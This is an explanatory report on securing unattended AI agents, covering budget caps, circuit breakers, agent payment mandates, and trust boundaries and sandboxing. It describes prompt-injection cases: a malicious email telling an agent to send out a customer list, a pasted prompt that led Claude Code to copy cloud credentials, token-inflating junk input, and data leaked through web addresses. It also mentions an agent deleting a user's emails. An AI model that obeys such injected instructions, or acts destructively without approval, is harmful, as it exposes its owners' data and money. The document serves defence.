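| Cap, budget announced | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Information about the budget added nothing. Announcing the budget seemed to help compared with saying nothing, but an irrelevant sentence helped slightly more, for reasons that remain unclear. A running countdown of the remaining tokens didn't help either. The experiment used openly available models much weaker than today's best, and a stronger model planning a week of work might make better use of the information, but the results give no reason to rely on it.

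In the table, enforcing the cap also lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per fixed program about twelvefold. Most of that saving came from runs that would have failed anyway. Without a cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and none of those fixed the program. A looser cap could have stopped those runs early while leaving the others more tokens. On a smaller set of programs, success rose from 63.0% with a budget for one attempt to 82.4% with a budget for four. Owners should probably set a cap at several times what a normal run uses, rather than just above it.

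### The admission rule

A hard cap needs a rule for deciding whether the next call may start. It isn't enough to compare the budget with the money already spent, because calls in progress will cost something too, and the exact price of a call is unknown until the model has finished writing. So a call should start only if:

money spent + money reserved + the call's maximum cost ≤ budget

The harness applies the rule in five steps:

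1. It works out the most the call could cost, using the length of the input, the maximum length it allows for the output, and the provider's prices.
2. It checks the inequality. If the call fits, the harness adds the maximum cost to the reserved total. If not, it refuses the call. The check and the reservation must be a single indivisible operation, so that no other call can get in between.
3. It sends the call to the provider.
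4. When the reply arrives, it adds the real cost to the money spent and removes the reservation, which frees whatever the call didn't use.
5. If the connection drops and the harness can't tell what the call cost, it keeps the reservation in place or charges the full amount. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, charges the maximum when it has no better measurement.

The reservation prevents a race between subagents. Suppose an agent has $5 left and starts three subagents, each about to make a call that could cost up to $4. Without reservations, all three can check the balance before any of them has paid, see $5, and go ahead. Together they could spend $12. With reservations, the first subagent sets aside $4, only $1 remains, and the harness refuses the other two. If the first call costs only $1, the harness releases the other $3. That leaves $4, enough for another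 subagent to make its call.

Khan reproduced this race with three subagents and a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. The subagents overspent in all 30 trials without a lock on the budget, but never did with a lock and reservations. The safe version did less work, though, because it reserved 31 units for each call and so let only one subagent start. The budget could have covered two calls, which would have cost 46 units.

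That waste depends on how well the harness can estimate the maximum. Khan's default method reserved about six times the real cost on average. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation close to the real cost, but added between one and two seconds to each call. That delay matters little for an agent working overnight, though it might bother a person waiting for an answer. Some models' hidden reasoning is a harder problem, because the provider bills for it but the limit on output may not cover it. For these models the developer also has to use the provider's own setting for limiting reasoning, or the real cost could exceed the "maximum cost" in the rule.

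Another way to prevent the race is to divide the money in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, an agent that hands over work must also hand over part of its budget, which the system deducts from the agent's balance. This is safe but can be too strict. If three subagents split $5 equally, each gets $1.67 and none can make a $4 call. Khan got the same result when the 60 units were split three ways. There was no overspending because no agent could start.

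Even simple budget software needs testing. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a subagent a negative budget. It also kept running after a dollar budget had reached zero. The next release fixed both faults. A simple test is to set a cap of a few cents, run a harmless loop and check that the loop stops.

### What a cap saves

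At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a routine run that uses 25,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.105. An agent that wakes every 15 minutes makes 2,880 such runs in 30 days and costs about $302, or roughly $10 a day.

One night the agent gets stuck and makes a call every 10 seconds. The record it sends to the model has grown to 90,000 tokens, so each call costs $0.30. Over eight hours, the agent makes 2,880 calls costing $864, nearly three times its normal monthly cost.

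With a $20 cap, the harness allows 66 calls, which cost $19.80, and blocks the 67th, so the loop ends after 11 minutes. With a $1 cap per run, the loop ends after three calls, within about half a minute.

The cap on each run works faster, but an always-on agent also needs a daily cap, because every trigger starts a new run with a fresh allowance. If the agent answers a customer whose email account sends automatic replies, each reply could trigger another answer, once a minute. Each run would finish properly and cost ten cents, well below its $1 cap, but the exchange would cost $144 a day. A daily cap of $20 would stop it after a little more than three hours. The day's running total has to be kept in durable storage, or each crash and restart would give the agent a new budget.

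The cost of normal runs also varies a lot, so setting a cap from the average alone is risky. Nabi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same coding task used up to 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) suggests comparing the cost of a typical run with that of the most expensive 5%. If a typical run costs 10 cents and one in 20 costs more than 40 cents, a $1 cap should rarely interrupt useful work, but a 20-cent cap would interrupt at least one run in 20.

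### Circuit breakers and loop detection

A budget stops a looping agent only after the whole budget is spent. A circuit breaker can stop it sooner, for example after ten failures in a row. If each of the accounting agent's calls was a failed attempt, that rule would have stopped it in about three seconds, at a cost of roughly $33.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that sits between the agent and everything it calls. The detector compares recent calls, their results and any confirmed changes in the outside world, and freezes the run if it finds identical calls, a recurring error or activity without progress. It uses fixed rules rather than a second model, so it adds very little overhead. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) likewise combines circuit breakers with spending caps and limits on the rate of actions, for agents that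 manage servers.

A model stuck in a loop doesn't always repeat itself exactly. It may reword its request each time, or edit a different line of code before running the same failing test. Bhati therefore proposes counting attempts that don't really improve the result of whatever check the work has to pass. Improvement is easy to measure when the check is a set of software tests, but much harder to measure for a task like finding a nice apartment.

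Detectors can also stop agents that are working properly. The bicycle shop's agent might check every hour whether some wheels have shipped, making the same call and getting the same answer all day. One solution is to count repeats only within a single run, so that separate scheduled checks don't add up. But if a real fault trips the breaker, it must stay tripped when the next timer goes off, or the agent will start the same loop again.

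### Attacks that run up the bill

Some people deliberately run up other people's AI bills, for example by feeding an agent material that makes it waste tokens. Chen and colleagues describe three versions of this attack: text that stays in the agent's record and adds to the cost of every later call, tools that return enormous results, and false errors that lead the agent to keep retrying. The agent may still finish its task, so the owner may not notice the attack until the bill arrives. An earlier study they cite found that such attacks could make a query up to 658 times more expensive.

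The first version requires only a long email. Suppose a stranger sends the agent 50,000 tokens of junk. The harness adds it to the record and resends the record with each call. Over 20 more calls, the junk adds a million input tokens to a run that should have cost ten cents. Those tokens cost $3 at the prices above, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the size of tool results and by replacing the full record with a short summary after each subtask. They generate the summary with fixed rules instead of a model.

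A cap limits the damage from these attacks, but an attacker may still be able to use up the day's $20 early in the morning, leaving the owner without an agent for the rest of the day. Any agent that accepts email from strangers should therefore have a separate, smaller budget for runs that strangers trigger, so that the owner's tasks can continue.

Attackers can also steal the access key for a paid model and use it directly. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in token costs. Thieves usually want to use or resell the access, but in what the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting", they aim to harm the victim financially. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports a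 CrowdStrike case in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed them down.

At METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, an attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent and got the agent to reveal its key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed around $600,000 worth of credits, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

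A budget in the harness can't limit spending on a stolen key, because the thief's calls don't go through the harness. The owner also needs a cap on the account at the model provider, which receives every call made with that key. The account cap can be somewhat higher than the harness budget, since it is there to catch spending that the harness budget misses.

### What owners and developers can cap today

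Developers can set many kinds of limits, but few fully cap running time and computing costs. The toolkits that Khan tested limit the number of steps. Model providers let developers limit the length of each answer, but this doesn't limit the number of answers. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes calls to many providers, tracks spending in dollars but checks the total after each call. AWS's Bedrock service can automatically cut off a session when spending crosses a threshold, but it can't set separate budgets for agents within a session or count what they spend with other providers.

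In Khan's main comparison, the three tools that limit steps and the two that track dollars exceeded a two-cent cap in all 30 trials. Khan's own software, which reserves money before each call, never did. The trials were nearly identical, so they amount to one clear demonstration for each tool rather than 30 separate pieces of evidence.

The dollar trackers' fault is minor for most owners. A tracker that checks after each call lets one call too many through, so if calls cost $0.30 each, an agent with a $20 cap could spend $20.30. Fifty subagents working at once could go over by $15. A single agent doesn't need special software to stay within its cap. In another of Khan's tests, a four-line counter using the same cost estimates did this as well as the special software.

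Individual users mostly have to rely on account settings. Albergotti advises putting a limit on automatic top-ups, and a prepaid balance with top-ups switched off is about the simplest hard cap. Companies can set limits for each employee. At Jenkins's company, many staff have to ask for approval when they reach theirs, though Mint quotes him as saying he had no such limit.

### When the cap stops work halfway

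A hard cap can stop an agent at a bad moment. It might have cancelled an old appointment but not yet booked the new one, or spent $19 on research but not started the report. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, traces the problem to the way computers manage ordinary programs. The operating system can end a program at a limit but cannot take into account what would be lost.

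*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) therefore uses two separate rules, one to prevent overspending and one to ensure that the agent leaves something usable behind. In practice, the second rule means saving a checkpoint after each completed step. The harness records what the agent has finished and what remains, so the research that cost $19 is still available in the morning and a later run can continue from there.

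The harness can also reserve some money for cleanup. If it reserves $2 of the $20 budget, the stuck loop ends after 60 calls instead of 66, which leaves six calls for the agent to save its work, finish the booking and write the owner a note. Chen and colleagues likewise set aside a fixed share of the budget for recovery before the run starts. The whole run shares that reserve, nothing can refill it, and the number of recovery attempts is limited. Without these restrictions, an attacker could get the agent more money by causing repeated failures.

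Cleaning up can repeat an action that already succeeded, such as a payment that went through just before the connection dropped. Chen and colleagues require the harness to check what happened before it repeats an action, and forbid a retry if it can't find out. Undoing work that has already reached other people is a separate and harder problem.

Better still, the system can refuse to start a job that the budget can't cover. In Chen and colleagues' system, each subtask receives its whole allowance at the beginning or doesn't start, and any retries must use that same allowance. This suits work with known steps and a clear test of completion, such as processing an order, much better than an open-ended request like "look after my bills", where nobody can list the subtasks in advance.

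Someone also has to deal with the work that a cap leaves unfinished. A survey of agents that run computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), treats a budget as a fixed point at which the agent must stop, hand over to a person or reverse its changes. Handing over saves computing costs but takes up the person's time. Bhati includes both in what the paper calls an "agentic autonomy budget", which has three parts: money, risk and human attention. The best plan is the one with the highest value of

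V − λC − μL − νH

where V is the expected value of the finished work, C is the computing cost, L is the expected loss from failures and H is the human attention the plan requires. The other symbols are weights that show how much the organisation cares about each cost. Bhati offers this as a way of thinking about the decision and has not tested it, and most owners could not put numbers on every term.

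Even a rough calculation can change where an owner sets the cap. Suppose a tight cap saves $18 overnight but leaves ten unfinished jobs that each take the owner five minutes to sort out. If she values her time at $30 an hour, those 50 minutes cost her $25, and she would have been better off with a higher cap. The answer changes if the extra $18 would only have paid for more failed attempts, or if each attempt carried a risk of damage.

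## How can an agent spend money while its owner is away?

An agent can also spend its owner's money on goods and services. A spending cap isn't enough to control these purchases, because it limits the price but doesn't settle whether the agent may buy anything at all. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* gives the example of an owner who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker but doesn't want one to arrive the next day. She may only want a shortlist, so an agent that treats the budget as permission to buy can misread her request while staying under the cap.

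To buy something in her absence, the agent needs a purchase permission that fixes at least six things:

| Term | For the coffee maker | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One of three named models | The agent buys a machine that takes only expensive capsules |
| Merchant | Either of two named shops | An unknown seller takes the money and sends nothing |
| Total | $100 including tax and delivery | A $95 machine costs $118 at checkout |
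| Number of purchases | One | A retry produces a second machine |
| Recurring charges | None, including free trials | The order starts a monthly coffee subscription |
| Expiry date | Sunday night | The agent buys one in March, after a friend has given her one |

The owner could write these terms in the agent's instructions, but the model might not follow them, so something outside the model has to check that the terms are met before the agent spends any money.

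### A purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. Its development continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The model may choose what to buy, but ordinary code at the shop and the payment companies checks its choice against conditions the buyer approved.

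Those conditions are in signed digital documents called mandates. An open mandate lists what the agent may buy or pay, and a closed mandate covers one exact order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, which an absent buyer would get like this:

1. The agent turns the request into conditions: one pair in women's size 9, from one named shop, for no more than $200. A screen run by ordinary software, with no model involved, shows them to the buyer.
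2. The buyer approves them with a check such as a fingerprint. The software then signs two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and in the sample they expire after an hour. The buyer can now leave.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed order with a total of $199.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that exact order, using its own key.
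5. The agent presents the payment mandates, open and closed, to the company that supplies the card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the signatures, the amount and the payee. If everything matches, it releases a substitute card number for this purchase.
6. The agent presents the substitute number and the goods mandates to the shop, which checks the item and the quantity. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandates again, and both send signed receipts.

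The shop and the payment companies verify different things. The shop can confirm that the buyer wanted these sneakers. The card issuer still decides whether to approve the charge, and it may receive the payment mandate and a signal that an agent is buying. If it receives the mandate, it can confirm that the buyer allowed up to $200 for this shop, but not that the shoes are the right size. AP2 separates the two sets of information for privacy, and investigators can use a shared code to match them in a dispute.

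AP2 allows the signature in step 2 to come from the buyer's own key or from the agent's provider, which signs for the buyer in the sneaker sample. Anyone relying on the provider's signature has to trust that the provider showed the buyer the right conditions.

### Two tickets under $200 each before Friday

Suppose an owner gives her agent this order on a Monday, for a particular concert. Before she signs anything, somebody has to settle whether the $200 includes fees and whether Friday is the deadline for buying or the date of the show. Say she wants fees included and the purchase made by the end of Thursday. The mandates would then allow exactly two tickets, from listed seat types, on one named ticket site, for a total of up to $399.98.

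AP2's standard conditions limit the total but not the price of each item. One ticket at $240 and another at $150 would pass because they total $390. Companies can define extra conditions, so a developer could add a limit per ticket, or the agent could list a single seat type with a single price.

**The price changes.** The agent finds two tickets at $180 each and the site signs an order for $360, but the price rises to $190 a ticket before the agent pays. The site must compare the agent's mandate with the latest version of the order, so it rejects the old one. The agent can then sign a new order for $380 without waking the owner, because her conditions still allow it. At $210 a ticket, the total would be $420, and the company supplying the card details would have to refuse.

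**A fee appears at checkout.** The two tickets cost $190 each, but the site adds a $15 service fee to each. The payment fails because the $410 total is over the limit, even though the advertised price was under $200 per ticket. If the site instead adds $12 of ticket insurance as a separate item, the $392 total is within the limit, but the order still fails because it must contain only the two tickets. The same $12 would go through if it were labelled as a service fee. No check on this payment can catch a fee that the venue collects at the door.

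**The agent tries to buy twice.** The payment succeeds, but the connection drops before the receipt arrives. If the agent assumes the order failed and places another, the owner gets four tickets for $760, even though each order on its own meets her conditions. AP2 forbids the agent to use the permission again until it has a signed receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected, so the agent must wait.

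This last protection is weaker than the others because the ban on reuse applies to the agent's own software, which AP2 otherwise treats as a possible attacker. Payment companies may reject a second order, but the documentation does not require them to. If the owner had allowed two ticket sites, neither would know about an order placed with the other, so only a payment company could spot the duplicate. It is safest for the company that supplies the card details to mark the permission as used before it releases the card number, much as a harness reserves money before a model call.

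For repeated purchases, AP2 has separate conditions for how often the agent may buy, how many times it may buy, and how much it may spend in total. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example of a running budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered a $1,000 budget as 100,000, assuming cents, might authorise $100,000.

### Visa's scheme and ChatGPT Wallet

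Card networks are building similar controls into their own systems. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced plans to connect Visa's payment tools to OpenAI's agents so that users would eventually not have to check out by hand each time. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants the agent can use and choose when it needs approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments).

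Limits on the amount and the merchant are easier for a card network to enforce than limits on the item, but they are looser. A $400 cap at one ticket site would prevent a huge bill, but it would allow two tickets to the wrong concert. AP2's goods mandate would catch that mistake if the ticket site had adopted the protocol.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires a person to approve every purchase. The owner adds a card once. When her dot is ready to pay, she sees the merchant, items, total and card, plus any shipping or recurring-payment terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. She approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the dot nor the shop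 gets the real number.

Like Meta's Muse, Wallet therefore can't buy anything while its owner is asleep. If the concert tickets go on sale at 3 a.m., the dot can find them and fill the basket, but the purchase has to wait for her. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* notes that the first release doesn't include this. Wallet is also limited to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible cards.

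For most purchases, asking the owner to approve the final total is a reasonable place to start. She sees the full amount, including any fee the shop has disclosed, so she doesn't have to anticipate every trick. However, she will miss some bargains, and some shows will sell out before she responds. She also has to check that the shop confirmed the order, because a payment can be approved without the order going through. If she wrongly assumes the order failed and tells the dot to try again, she could cause a duplicate purchase.

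### Cards already saved on shopping sites

Wallet's biometric check and substitute card number protect only purchases made through Wallet. Tom's Guide points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on merchants' websites. The dot is still supposed to get approval, but if it misunderstands what its owner approved, the shop has no signed conditions to check and sees only an order from a logged-in customer.

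The magazine suggests a standing instruction never to buy anything, start a free trial or take out a subscription without explicit approval. That instruction is worth adding, but a stronger measure is to delete saved cards from every site where the agent can log in, or to have the harness block the final order button. An owner who needs a card on file could save a virtual card with a low limit, if her bank offers one. She can't do this in Wallet, which didn't accept virtual cards at launch.

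### Do shoppers trust agents to pay?

People seem more willing to let AI find a product than to let it pay. EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* cites a November 2025 survey across several regions, in which 83% of shoppers had used an AI tool while shopping in the previous six months. That figure includes uses as simple as asking a chatbot about headphones. According to EMARKETER, true purchasing by agents was largely unavailable to consumers when Visa announced its deal, so the survey can't show whether people would trust agents to buy things for them.

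Later evidence is consistent with this but doesn't measure the gap. NEPM, citing the security company DataDome, reports that retailers' web traffic from agents grew 47% on Black Friday 2026, compared with 28% for human shoppers. These figures cover visits, not purchases. NEPM also reports that trust "plummets at checkout" and that shoppers still prefer to complete the purchase themselves, though it cites no survey or percentage. One enthusiastic Muse user it interviewed had connected his credit card but refused to connect his bank account.

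Some of the caution may be about whose interests the agent serves. Lindsay Owens, who runs the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, told CBS News that companies could steer users toward products that earn the companies commissions (*How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*). Limiting the agent's permission to named items would restrict this, but a request like "find me a good coffee maker" leaves plenty of room for it. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026).

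### Why shops and banks block agents

Even a carefully written permission doesn't help if the seller blocks the agent. Amazon doesn't let agents buy on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. JPMorgan and Schwab also block agents, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) includes Delta among the companies that do.

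Retailers sometimes block agents by accident. They have spent years tuning their defences to stop automated checkout, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that they now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. Fraud systems may also decline an honest purchase because it looks automated. OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, and is working with fraud-prevention companies so that their systems recognise its agents.

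Companies that block agents on purpose see risks in letting them buy. Fortune (2026) reports that banks and retailers both worry that a customer could overspend, the agent could buy the wrong item, or the customer could deny having authorised the purchase. Banks also expect more fraud claims. A shop that sends the goods and then loses the dispute can lose both the goods and the money.

The Stanford economist Neale Mahoney thinks companies block agents mainly to protect revenue. He told CBS News that they have an incentive to do so because agents make it harder to profit from customers who give up. Mahoney co-wrote a Groundwork Collaborative report estimating that chores such as customer service and cancellations cost Americans $165 billion a year in time and fees.

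That argument is most convincing for refunds and cancellations, where a company keeps money if the agent can't get through. It is less convincing for sales, because a shop that blocks a buyer's agent may lose the sale, though it might still come out ahead if the customer returns in person and sees its advertisements and extras. Companies can be motivated by both fraud and profit, and their future behavior will be better evidence of which matters more than their public statements. If fraud is the main worry, they should start admitting agents that identify themselves and carry signed proof of what the buyer approved. If they continue to block those agents, Mahoney's explanation will look stronger.

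### Who bears the loss in a dispute?

No single rule covers a bad purchase by an agent. According to Fortune, Visa plans to judge these disputes as it does any others, by asking whether the consumer really intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. But an agent can make a bad purchase even when both answers are yes. For example, an owner might want concert tickets and the site might sell them properly, but the agent might choose seats behind a pillar.

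AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how to match the mandates and receipts that serve as evidence in a dispute, but leaves dispute resolution outside its scope. In its description of the protocol, PayPal says that accountability falls on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and not on the agent. Excluding the agent makes sense because software can't pay a refund, but the list also leaves out the company that built the agent.

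The signed records would help the ticket buyer in some disputes and hurt her in others. If the site charged $420, her mandate would show that the payment exceeded her limit, and she would have a strong case against whoever failed to check it. If the agent bought poor seats that met her conditions, the mandate would show that she had allowed them, and she would probably bear the loss unless the site offered a refund. The duplicate order is harder to resolve because she allowed only one purchase, but each order looks valid by itself. The agent's provider may be most at fault in that case.

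Wallet's approval record works in a similar way. It shows what she agreed to buy, which helps if the shop sends something else but makes it harder to deny the purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that cardholders keep their existing protections for eligible disputes. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* gives a defective item as an example, and the merchant still handles returns.

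Owners who give an agent their bank login are the least protected. Wells Fargo's updated terms make customers solely responsible for anything an agent does with their login details, according to NEPM. The bank also reserves the right to block such tools. An owner who wants an agent to pay bills overnight should first read her bank's terms, and give the agent a card with a low limit instead of her login.

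## What should an unattended agent be able to reach?

An agent's access limits how much damage a mistake or an attack can do, and an absent owner can't step in to restrict that access. Giving the agent a low-limit card instead of a bank login means it can lose only what the card allows, not the whole balance. The same reasoning applies to email, files and every other account the owner connects.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents of this kind are insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access to the computer. Trust boundaries separate these elements. A trust boundary is a point where software checks the data or requests passing through because one side deserves less trust than the other.

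### The parts of an email agent

The bicycle shop's agent reads customers' emails and the shop's files. Six parts of the system deserve different amounts of trust.

| Part | How far to trust it | What the boundary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's instructions | Highly, once software has confirmed they came from her | Accept them only through a channel that checks her identity |
| Outside content, such as emails and web pages | Not at all | Label it as data and limit its size |
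| Model | Not as a safeguard, because the text it reads can steer it | Treat each tool call as a request, never as a command |
| Harness | Fully, so it should be simple and well tested | Check the details of each request |
| Credentials | Anyone who holds them can use them | Keep them where the model and its programs can't read them |
| Connected services, such as mail and customer records | Mostly, but they can do more than the agent needs | Grant the narrowest access the service offers |

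The model gets a low rating even though recent models resist manipulation well. Podala Narasimha argues that training and careful prompts make a takeover less likely but do not rule it out, so every other control should still work if an attacker has full command of the model.

Even instructions from a trusted user can carry an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup, but one step told the agent to copy the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, there was nothing unusual for the model to detect. Limits on the agent's access to files and network connections would have stopped the transfer.

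### One malicious email

Suppose a stranger writes to the shop at 3 a.m., posing as a customer with faulty brakes. Further down, the message tells the agent to collect the shop's customer list and send it to the stranger. The attack has to get through several boundaries:

1. The harness labels the message as outside content, so it can't pass for an instruction from the owner. Podala Narasimha's design also strips out formatting that attackers use to hide text. A plainly worded request survives both measures.
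2. The model reads the message and will probably ignore the instruction. In a Gray Swan test that Anthropic cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Newer models may do better, but a stranger can try again every night.
3. If the model obeys, it requests the customer list. The harness lets a run that began with a customer's email look up only that customer's record, so it refuses.
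4. If a fault in the harness lets the list through, the model may try to email it. The agent's mail credential covers reading and drafting only, so the mail service refuses to send.
5. The model may then write a short program to upload the list to a website. The program runs in a sandbox that can't connect to that site.
6. Finally, the model may put the list in its draft reply. The reply is supposed to go to the stranger, so nothing about the recipient looks wrong. The only check left is the owner, who reads her drafts at 8:20.

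The last route is why the limit on reading in step 3 matters more than the limits on sending. A business has to answer people it doesn't know, and any of them could be the attacker, but an agent that has seen only one customer's record can't leak any other customer's.

Every, a publisher with a consulting arm, runs an always-on agent called Claudie with its own email address. Attackers found the address, which Every had never made public, and sent phishing emails impersonating the chief executive. Claudie moved the emails to spam, and a block on outgoing email would have prevented it from replying anyway.

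### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who uses prompt injection to steal data needs all three, because the attacker hides instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent send the private data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

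An agent with permission to read and send its owner's email has all three parts of the trifecta, even if she connects nothing else. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* explains that an inbox holds sensitive information and messages from strangers, and is also a channel to the outside.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, turns this observation into a design rule with wider categories. Podala Narasimha lists them as reading untrusted input, reaching sensitive data or using special privileges, and changing something or contacting the outside world. A session should combine at most two of the three unless a person approves.

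The wider third category makes a difference for the shop:

| What the agent can do | Has the lethal trifecta? | Meets the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Read email and send replies | Yes | No |
| Read, file and delete email, with no way to send data out | No | No |
| Read email and draft replies for the owner to send | No | Yes, because she approves the final step |
| Send appointment reminders without reading any outside text | No | Yes |

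The second agent can't leak anything, but a malicious email could still get it to empty the inbox. The Rule of Two would also have required approval before Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, although no attacker was involved.

The third agent passes only if it can't affect the outside world except by drafting. The shop's agent also checks a supplier's website each morning at 7:00, and a web address can carry data. If the agent can open any address, it can add a customer's phone number to the end of one, and whoever runs the site can read the number in the site's records. The owner could split the work so that runs that read email have no web access and runs that check the supplier can't open the inbox.

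That split is less reliable for an always-on agent than for a chatbot, because the agent's runs share a memory. If the agent saves a note based on a malicious email at 3 a.m., the 7 a.m. run can read it, so the harness should treat notes based on outside content as outside content too.

Neither rule covers everything an attacker might want. An agent that can only read email and write to its owner could still mislead her, perhaps by reporting that a supplier has changed its bank details, and she might then make the fraudulent payment herself.

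### CaMeL: separating control from data

Prompt injection works because an ordinary agent reads instructions and data in the same text stream. CaMeL, a design from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), separates the two. Podala Narasimha describes its main parts as a privileged planner, a quarantined reader and an interpreter. The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the plan and tracks how each piece of data may be used.

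In the bicycle shop, such a system might work like this:

1. The owner asks for a draft reply to each new complaint, offering the next free appointment. The planner, a model that never sees the emails, turns this into fixed steps: extract the problem, find the sender's last repair, look up a free slot, write the draft.
2. The reader, a model with no tools, goes through the email and returns only the values the plan calls for, such as "brakes" and "Thursday morning".
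3. The interpreter fills in the values and carries out the steps. It keeps a record of where each value came from, and checks that record before a tool uses the value.

The stranger's email can still cause a wrong value, such as "Thursday" when the real customer wanted Friday. But it can't add a step that fetches the customer list, because the planner fixed the steps without reading the email. This protection comes from the structure, so it doesn't depend on the reader recognising an attack, which is why Podala Narasimha cites CaMeL as evidence that strong guarantees are possible.

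This design makes the agent less flexible. A reader that passes on a few values leaves out details, such as the customer's mention that she has a race on Saturday. The planner also has to set the steps before the reader processes the email. That suits repair complaints, but it works badly for "deal with whatever came in overnight", where the right action depends on what the emails contain.

Later designs use parts of the idea. Podala Narasimha gives the planner and the reader separate accounts and tools, and gives the reader no network access. Anthropic notes that a subagent can read untrusted content and return structured facts, but warns that this opens a new route for attack if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than it would trust the original text. OpenClaw marks a turn of the agent's loop as tainted once text from the network enters it. According to its documentation,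 text that arrives through other tools doesn't set the mark, which leaves a gap.

### Separate machines and limited files

The company Every runs its agent Claudie on a dedicated Mac mini. Thoughtworks recommends running an agent on a cloud machine or a separate computer, or at least under a separate user account. It also advises owners to treat the machine as disposable and assume that somebody will break into it. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents makes a machine easier to discard by storing the agent's state elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), a run can continue from its last checkpoint in a new sandbox if the old one is lost.

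Running an agent on a separate machine protects the files on the owner's computer, but not the accounts she connects to the agent. Yue's agent could have deleted her email just as easily from a dedicated Mac mini.

Inside the machine, another boundary should separate the harness from the programs the model writes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, putting the whole application in one virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, leaves the shell, the credentials and the message channels exposed to each other. OpenClaw can run the model's commands in a sandbox separate from its trusted gateway, but sandboxing is off by default, so the owner has to set it up.

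Sandboxes differ in strength. Ordinary containers keep programs separate but share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so one flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Podala Narasimha recommends gVisor, which puts a second kernel-like layer between the program and the host's kernel, or Kata Containers, which runs each sandbox in its own small virtual machine. In Anthropic's experience, established tools like these have held up, but the custom software it built around them has failed.

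File permissions limit what the agent can damage inside the boundary. Claude Cowork offers three modes for a folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting, which suits an agent that files invoices. The software also has to follow shortcuts before it checks a path, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder could lead to a forbidden one.

Settings files need particular care. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran code before Claude Code's user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command, which Claude Code ran at startup before showing the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed these faults by changing Claude Code to read such files only after the user has agreed.

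### The network allowlist

An allowlist specifies the addresses an agent can connect to and blocks the rest. Thoughtworks calls limits on outgoing connections the most underrated control for agent safety. Podala Narasimha's design permits connections only to the model provider, the gateway that carries out tool calls and the service that translates domain names into IP addresses. Sandboxes for generated code usually get no outside connections.

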